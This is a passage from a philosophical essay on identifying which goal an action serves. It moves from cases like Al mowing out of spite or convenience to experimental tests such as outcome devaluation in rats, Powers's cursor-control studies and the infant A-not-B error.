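Answering these questions would usually tell us what we wanted to know. Walden doubts that the last kind belongs in the explanation, because learning that Telemachus would have gone anywhere does not help explain why he went to Sparta. But we can learn a good deal about somebody's goal from what they would have done instead, even if that isn't what we mean when we name the goal.

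### A reason held in reserve

The table rests on the assumption that an agent who loses one reason does not then act on the other. Capraru describes a shopper who goes to the supermarket because avocados are on discount every Thursday. He is also running out of yogurt, but he never thinks of it. He goes only for the avocados, but if the discount had been cancelled, he would have consulted his usual checklist, noticed that he needed yogurt and gone anyway.

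Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, answered an earlier case of this sort, in which someone goes to an egg stand to see the farmer she has fallen for and also plans to make omelettes. Fritts argues that the plan to make omelettes does not motivate her trip, and that something besides the farmer's absence would have to change before it did. So in the nearest situation without the farmer, she stays at home. Capraru designed the checklist to block this answer, since the shopper always consults it when he is unsure whether to go.

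Al could easily be like the shopper. Suppose he mows out of spite and never thinks about his schedule. If the neighbour had been away, he would have checked his calendar and mowed anyway. If his calendar had been different, he would still have mowed out of spite. Now suppose he mows because of his schedule but would otherwise have mowed out of spite. He would again have mowed in both situations, so the first two rows of the table no longer separate the goals. The trumpet does not help much either, because if Al wants revenge, he might play it and then mow as well.

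Perhaps we can tell which goal Al acted for by looking at what he does if the act fails. Grigore (2022), in *Explaining Actions*, discusses the philosopher Arthur Collins's proposal that giving an outcome as someone's reason implies that, if it had not occurred, they would have compensated for at least some obstacles. If Al mowed for revenge and the neighbour sleeps through it, he will presumably try something else. But if he mowed because of his schedule, he still wants revenge and may also try something else. His later efforts therefore show that he wants revenge, which we already knew, but not that he mowed to get it.

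Löhrer accepts that two explanations could fit everything we know equally well, but thinks such cases are extremely rare. Löhrer also argues that causalists are no better off, because they cannot watch the causal chain in Al's brain and have to rely on the same evidence. This is right about how we find out which goal Al acted for, but it does not settle what makes one answer true when the evidence is balanced. A causalist can say that one desire caused the mowing and the other did not, even if nobody learns which. Sehon can say that Al directed his mowing at revenge, and that this is a basic fact. Löhrer calls the result a stalemate.

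The two answers differ, however, for anyone who wants a reductive analysis. Sehon's answer does not try to provide one, because he doubts that there is any reductive analysis of directing behaviour at a goal. If we turned his tests into a reduction, by making Al's goal consist in what he would have done, the reduction would fail in cases where an agent holds a reason in reserve.

Capraru thinks such non-causal accounts answer Davidson's original argument but face a different problem. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their acts from their reasons much better than by chance. If reasons never cause acts, this looks like a huge coincidence. Sehon replies that each act has some causal story, but that the stories have nothing in common in the terms of physical science. Capraru answers that they might still have something in common at the level of cognitive science,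 as natural selection follows a general pattern that physics will probably never describe. This is a good argument that desires are among the causes of acts, but it doesn't settle what kind of causing makes a desire the one Al acted on, so the climber is still a problem.

### Acts done for both goals

Al might also have mowed for both reasons, which could happen in several ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting up to mow takes 5 units of effort, and that convenience is worth 3 units to him and revenge 4. Together they are worth 7, which is enough to get him out of bed. If either reason disappeared, he would stay there, so the tests correctly identify both goals.

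Now suppose that the effort is only 2, so either reason alone would be enough to make him mow. He might be acting for both reasons, for revenge with convenience in reserve, or for convenience with revenge in reserve. The strength of each desire is the same in all three cases, and in each he would still mow if he lost one of them. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that causalists need the idea that some reasons move us more strongly than others to explain why an agent acts on one reason rather than another, and that their opponents can use it too. But strength alone does not identify the goal. A shopper may need yogurt more than avocados and still go for the avocados because they are what he thought of.

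Two goals can also explain different features of one act. Al may mow because the grass is long, and mow at six instead of ten because of his neighbour. "Why did he mow?" and "Why did he mow at six?" then have different answers, so it would be a mistake to treat the two goals as competing explanations.

Ellis (2006), in *Multiple objectives*, argues that the theory of action in general lacks an account of which ends are involved in which decisions. The usual account is that people act to achieve their ends given their beliefs. But most options are good in some ways and poor in others, so we also need to know whether a single goal guides each choice or several goals jointly determine it.

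An earlier dissertation, *Multiple Objectives* (2001), starts from the theory that people act to best satisfy their *activated* desires, and asks how desires that favour different options can together determine a choice. Some philosophers think this is impossible because values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure. The dissertation rejects the view of objectives behind that claim. It argues that people develop priorities among their ends from experience. Each end ranks the options, and people calibrate these rankings against one another. For example, someone who has often regretted petty revenge may come to give it less weight against a good night's sleep.

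This is a plausible account of how several ends could lead to one decision. Al's case is simpler in one way, because his ends favour the same option and he has no conflict to resolve. But their agreement also makes it hard to tell which of them were involved. From Al's priorities we can learn how much revenge counts for him when he considers it, but not whether it counted this morning. The word "activated" marks the right distinction, but a reductive analysis must still specify what activates a desire in a particular act, much as Tugby's account had to specify what makes a power active.

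### When "which goal was it?" has no single answer

People do not always act for exactly one goal. Stoutland argues that they often act for a reason without having a further goal. Someone may wave back at a friend across the street simply as a friendly response, or swim in the morning just because they enjoy it. Asking what these acts were means to could lead us to invent a goal. In other cases people act for more than one goal, as when Al needed both reasons to get out of bed.

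The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright went further in his later work. As Kietzmann explains, he held that the effective reason simply is the one that the best interpretation of the act identifies. The interpretation should fit what we know of the agent's life and character, and ideally the agent should come to agree with it. On this view, no causal fact makes the interpretation true. Kietzmann applies this to Adrian, who gives money to a friend in trouble and sincerely thinks he is helping her, though his real motive is to appear generous. If Adrian eventually accepts our account of him, von Wright would say that he has connected his act with its motives in a new way rather than discovered a hidden cause.

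This view makes it too easy for the question to have no answer, since it implies that there is nothing more to find out if two interpretations of Al fit equally well and he accepts both. Al may have mowed in a fury, forgotten about it by lunchtime and sincerely told everyone that he was just getting the job done. Everything else we know about him might fit that explanation. He would still have mowed for revenge, even if we never found out.

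A better candidate is a case in which a desire contributes only slightly. Suppose Al goes out to mow because his week is full, and the thought of his neighbour's face makes him a little quicker to put his boots on. Revenge is not one of his goals if the thought merely amuses him, but it is if he would have gone back to bed without that thought. There may be no exact point between these cases at which revenge becomes one of his goals, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Someone who knew every cause of the mowing, and everything Al would have done in other circumstances, could then reasonably decline to say whether he had one goal or two.

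## Experiments that tell one goal from another

An experimenter can change what a rat wants, or what its actions lead to, and see whether its behaviour changes. We can't do the same with Al mowing his lawn, because we can't rerun that morning.

To tell which goal an act serves, an experimenter lists the possible goals, finds circumstances in which they call for different behaviour, and brings those circumstances about. For example, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road. The car may be chasing him, or it may only be going to the same town. Both goals call for the same driving while he keeps to the road, but if he turns off across a field, only chasing him requires the car to follow. An observer could wait for him to turn off, but calling him into the field is quicker.

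### Spoiling the food

A rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing in order to get the food, or out of a habit that past food created and that no longer depends on what pressing brings. A rat that likes the food will press in either case, so psychologists make the rat dislike the food, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received a second type of food whether or not they pressed. In one experiment they got the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods strictly alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. (The usual method is to inject a rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill,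 after it has eaten the food.) Finally, they let the rats press the lever but delivered no food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

The control group was needed because an aversion to any food might make a rat press less. Every rat had an aversion to one of two familiar foods, and further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the rats had earned that food by pressing.

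Withholding the food was just as important. If pressing had produced the spoiled food, the rats could have tasted it and stopped, which would show only that unpleasant results discourage pressing. Since pressing produced nothing in either group, the difference between them must have come from combining two earlier lessons, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) shows what can happen without this precaution. Rats in that experiment had learned which of two levers to press for each of two stimuli. When no food came, rats with and without an aversion to the food pressed the correct lever about equally often, but when food did come, the rats with the aversion pressed less. The second result alone would have wrongly suggested that they had already been pressing to get the food before the test.

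The test without food is also a missing-goal case. The control rats pressed for food that never came, so no food sent them signals and no press succeeded. The experimenters could still tell that food was the goal, because pressing depended on how much the rats valued the food. This is a fairly mild case, since all the rats had earned that food before, but the method also works when the goal is unattainable. If the prospector in the barren hill puts down his spade on hearing that gold has become worthless, that is good evidence that he was digging for gold.

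Changes of mind caused problems for counterfactual definitions, as when the offer of salmon removed the cat's goal of catching a mouse. Devaluation experiments make use of such changes. The experimenter changes the goal on purpose and checks whether the act changes with it.

The result also counts against the view that an animal's past successes alone determine its goal. Both groups had the same history of pressing and being fed, so on that view they should have pressed equally. Their pressing must have been guided partly by information about which food it would bring. Adams and Dickinson likewise discussed their results as evidence on whether rats encode the food as part of what they learn about the lever. The result supports the representational account, though only in a modest form, since a rat could encode a food by its taste without representing it as food.

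### Two acts for two foods

A rat that has been ill might dislike the whole experiment. In 1985 the psychologists Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla controlled for this by training each rat to earn two foods by two different acts. Suppose a rat presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution, and an experimenter then makes the rat dislike the pellets. If the rat is just unwell or less hungry, it should do less of both. If it performs each act to get the food that act earns, it should press less but keep pulling. In experiments of this kind, only the act that earned the disliked food declines.

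Experimenters still use this design. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), each rat had a 15-minute session with one food on one day and with a second food on the next, for five two-day cycles. It received lithium chloride, which made it ill, after one food and a harmless salt solution after the other. The food paired with illness was pellets for half the rats and sugar solution for the rest. All the rats therefore fell ill equally often, and neither the taste of a particular food nor illness in general could explain a difference in pressing between the levers.

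This design matches two acts with two outcomes, whereas the multiple-goals problem usually concerns one act that leads to both. In an extension that could deal with some of these cases, every press delivers a pellet and some sugar solution, and the experimenter spoils the pellets for one group, the sugar for a second and both for a third. If spoiling the pellets stops the pressing and spoiling the sugar makes no difference, the rats were pressing for pellets. If pressing is worth the effort only for both foods together, spoiling either one will stop it. But if either food is enough, only the third group will stop. That result would show that the rats will work for either food, but not which one they were working for when both were good, so devaluation does not solve the case of Al's reason held in reserve.

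### When the act no longer depends on the food

The test's outcome can depend on how long the animals have trained. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, credit Adams with discovering that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but not after very long training. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports a similar contrast in mice with two levers and two rewards. Pressing fell significantly between the last day of training and the test only in mice with short training, and only on the lever for the devalued reward.

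Dickinson argued that long training turns pressing into a habit because the rat stops experiencing a drop in food when it presses less. This happens once the rat presses quickly all the time and so gets food all the time. The amount of training is not itself the cause, because a short period of training can also produce a habit if the food depends only weakly on how fast the rat presses. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

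Later results show that long training does not always make an act independent of its outcome. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite of Adams's finding in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats trained for at least 100 sessions to press a lever for alcohol still pressed less when they were allowed to drink alcohol before the test, although some rats became less sensitive over time and others more sensitive. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, so insensitivity can come before sensitivity as well as after it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in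 people experimentally.

When an overtrained rat keeps pressing even though it would refuse the food, the result is awkward for Wright's analysis. The rat presses because pressing has tended to bring food, so its pressing meets both of his clauses. Yet its persistence suggests that it is not pressing in order to get the food. A defender could reply that the rat is still after the food and has failed to take its own change of taste into account. That may be true of some rats, but if we accept the reply, continued pressing is no longer evidence that a rat is pressing out of habit rather than for food.

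Many animals fall between habit and goal-directed action. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, notes that rats in Dickinson's experiments pressed less after the food was devalued but did not stop. The drop is hard to explain if they pressed only out of habit, and the continued pressing is hard to explain if they pressed only for the food. He answers that a habitual process and a goal-directed one can guide the same act together, so the rats may have pressed partly for the food. He cites a similar finding from a cinema, where people with a strong habit of eating popcorn ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it.

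### Disturbing what the agent controls

Devaluation changes what an animal wants, but an experimenter can also leave its wants alone and interfere with what it is trying to bring about. Powers (1978) built a test on this idea in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. He thought that an agent acts to keep some quantity it senses at an internally set level, and that "purpose" is another name for this setting. To find the quantity, we disturb a candidate and see whether the agent's behaviour cancels the disturbance.

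In his simplest experiment, a person used a handle to hold a mark, or cursor, level with a row of dots on a screen. A computer added a disturbance that changed at random and that the person could not see:

cursor position = handle position + disturbance

Suppose the disturbance pushes the cursor up 10 units. If the person is not controlling the cursor, it ends up 10 units too high. Now suppose the person moves the handle down 30 units for every unit of error that remains, which is about the lowest sensitivity Powers estimated for his subjects. If the remaining error is *e*, then *e* = 10 − 30*e*, so *e* is 10/31, or about 0.32. The handle has moved down about 9.68 units and cancelled nearly 97 per cent of the disturbance.

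Powers then gave people four cursors and one handle. Moving the handle up raised cursors 1 and 3 and lowered cursors 2 and 4 by the same amount. Each cursor also had its own random disturbance. He asked people to choose any one cursor and hold it still. Suppose all four cursors start at zero and the disturbances at some moment are +6, −4, +2 and +5. The table shows where the handle and the cursors would be if the person controlled the chosen quantity perfectly.

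| What the person is controlling | Handle | Cursor 1 | Cursor 2 | Cursor 3 | Cursor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1 stays at zero | −6 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 11 |
| Cursor 2 stays at zero | −4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |
| Cursors 1 and 4 stay level with each other | −0.5 | 5.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

An observer who sees a cursor at zero at a single moment might not know whether it is there on purpose or by chance. Over time, the disturbances change and only the controlled quantity stays steady. To measure this, Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it actually varied. His stability factor is zero if the two are equal and negative if the cursor varies less than expected. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled ones scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in runs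 of ten minutes.

The last row of the table comes from a further experiment, in which he asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant. They could keep two cursors level while both wandered up and down, or keep three in a straight line. He counted sixteen quantities that a person could control, though only one at a time, because the handle moves in only one dimension. Moving the handle affects all sixteen, whichever one the person has chosen, so a list of the effects of someone's hand movements would include the goal and fifteen side effects. The test identifies which of the sixteen is the goal.

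Powers added a check that the agent senses the quantity. When he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, whereas covering the other cursors made no difference. He also found that looking for whatever varies most closely with the person's movements fails to identify the goal. The handle's position hardly correlated with that of the cursor the person was watching and controlling (usually less than 0.1), but it correlated almost perfectly with the invisible disturbance (usually more than 0.99).

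Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press levers. Suppose a rat keeps its food intake at 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, so it has to press 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses instead, the rat should press 40 times a minute. If a pellet still takes 10 presses but an experimenter adds 1.5 free pellets a minute, the rat needs only 0.5 more, so its pressing should drop to 5 times a minute. At 2 free pellets a minute it should stop. A rat that pressed for the sake of pressing would have no reason to change its rate in these ways. Powers thought the known results agreed with these predictions, except on schedules that require extreme effort.

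Powers's test can work for a goal that the agent keeps narrowly missing, because it measures resistance to disturbance rather than success. It works less well when the goal is out of reach. A car on a hill too steep for its cruise control already has its throttle fully open, so it cannot respond to a headwind, and by the test it would seem not to be controlling its speed. If the prospector's hill is barren, there is no find of gold to disturb, and it would be better to see what the prospector does when the price of gold falls.

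### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Powers's stability factor measures how well somebody controls a chosen quantity. In 2020, Lee and McShea tried to give biologists a way to measure goal-directedness in general. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, class this approach with accounts based on persistence and plasticity, and note that it covers both bacteria and people.

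An experimenter could measure both persistence and plasticity in a bacterium climbing a food gradient. McShea and Babcock explain that the bacterium constantly strays from its path, partly because of the water's resistance and partly because it steers imperfectly. One simple way to measure persistence would be to knock it off course a hundred times and count how often it turned back towards the food within ten seconds. A similar test of plasticity would be to release it at twenty different points and count how often it reached the food. With invented figures of 80 recoveries and 15 arrivals, it would score 0.8 for persistence and 0.75 for plasticity. Such scores would let us compare bacteria with falcons, and they fit the view that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

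But an experimenter has to decide what counts as recovering before she starts counting. The experimenter above counted turns towards the food. She would have got the same scores by counting turns towards the highest concentration of a certain chemical, because the food was the source of the chemical. The score measures how strongly behaviour converges on an outcome that we have already named. To compare the two candidate goals, she would still have to put the chemical in one place and the food in another.

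### Infants who search in the wrong place

The experimenters discussed so far learned about goals by changing the value of an outcome or disturbing it. Barandiaran and Rama look instead at a systematic failure called the A-not-B error, in which an infant watches an adult hide a toy at place B but searches for it at place A. Infants of 8 to 12 months make this error when they have already found the toy at A at least three times and have to wait a few seconds before searching. More trials at A make the error more likely, and so does a longer delay, up to a point.

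Several experiments that Barandiaran and Rama review suggest that the infant's last search repeats a practised movement, though an onlooker who saw only that search might conclude that the infant wanted to get to A. In one, experimenters moved infants to the other side of the table after the trials at A, which swapped left and right. The infants then found the toy at B, because they kept going to their own left. Infants also do much better on the B trials if they can stand instead of sit. Standing interrupts the practised movements but does not make the toy more attractive.

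After searching in the wrong place, infants look at the people around them more than before, which suggests that reaching A was not their goal. They may repeat the mistake for five to seven trials before correcting it. An agent's next action after a failure is some of the best evidence of what it wanted, and an infant that goes straight on from A to search at B is still looking for the toy. Experimental psychologists consulted by Barandiaran and Rama said that some infants do this, but the published literature contains little about what happens immediately after a failure.

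Barandiaran and Rama interpret the error as a conflict. The memory of earlier movements biases the infant towards A, while a short-lived memory of the hiding biases it towards B. Infants do not reliably make the error when experimenters record where they look, and they may look towards B while crawling towards A. This favours a conflict of some kind over the simplest rival explanation, that the infant has one goal, the toy, and is wrong about where it is. If that were so, the infant should look and reach towards the same wrong place.

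It is less clear whether this is a conflict between *goals*. Barandiaran and Rama say that a bare habit has the goal of repeating itself, and that this goal clashes with reaching the toy. If so, an infant that reaches A has achieved one of its goals, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is half satisfied. The same objection applied to the view that somebody waves at a waiter in order to preserve the ability to wave. It seems simpler to say that the infant has one goal and a habit that gets in its way, just as a cinema-goer may eat stale popcorn out of habit without wanting it. Barandiaran and Rama also suggest that the infant may want to please the adult. That would be a second goal, and an experimenter could test for it by having the adult leave the room before the search.

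### Candidates that nobody has separated

All these methods choose a goal from a list, so they cannot identify one that is missing from it. An experimenter who tests whether rats press for pellets or for sugar will not discover that they like the click of the lever. A longer list helps only if the experimenter can distinguish the goals on it. In the four-cursor experiment, the handle moves cursors 1 and 3 identically. If Powers had also given them the same disturbance, they would have moved together throughout, and his stability factor would have been the same for both. Covering one cursor at a time might still have shown which one the person was watching. Separating food from its taste, or a baby's milk from the cuddle that comes with it, takes more ingenuity.

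An experiment that separates two candidate goals can also mislead. Hill and colleagues argue that organisms start and stop their acts in response to markers, physical signs that usually accompany the thing that matters. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a blood clot, have no receptor for injuries. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood. If an experimenter presented this sequence without an injury, the platelets would still respond, but it would be wrong to infer that the goal of clotting was contact with the sequence. Hill and colleagues treat a clot without an injury as a mistake, which seems right, but the experiment shows only whether the sequence or the injury triggers the response. To call the clot a mistake, we need a reason to think that clotting is for closing wounds, and Hill and colleagues base theirs on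 what the organism needs to survive. A cat that pounces on rustling leaves raises the same question, though what it does next may help to answer it, since it can sniff at the leaves and walk away.

It is still hard to tell what a single act was for. Adams and Dickinson compared groups of rats over many presses. Their result shows that the food mattered to the pressing, but if habits and goals both contribute, it does not show what any one press was for. When an act lasts longer, an experimenter can intervene while it is happening. Powers could disturb a cursor throughout a 60-second run, and somebody could tell Al, when he is halfway across the lawn, that his neighbour has gone away for the week. If Al switches off the mower and goes back to bed, that is good evidence that he was mowing for revenge. If he carries on, he may never have been mowing for revenge, or he may have just remembered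 that he will be too busy to mow later in the week.
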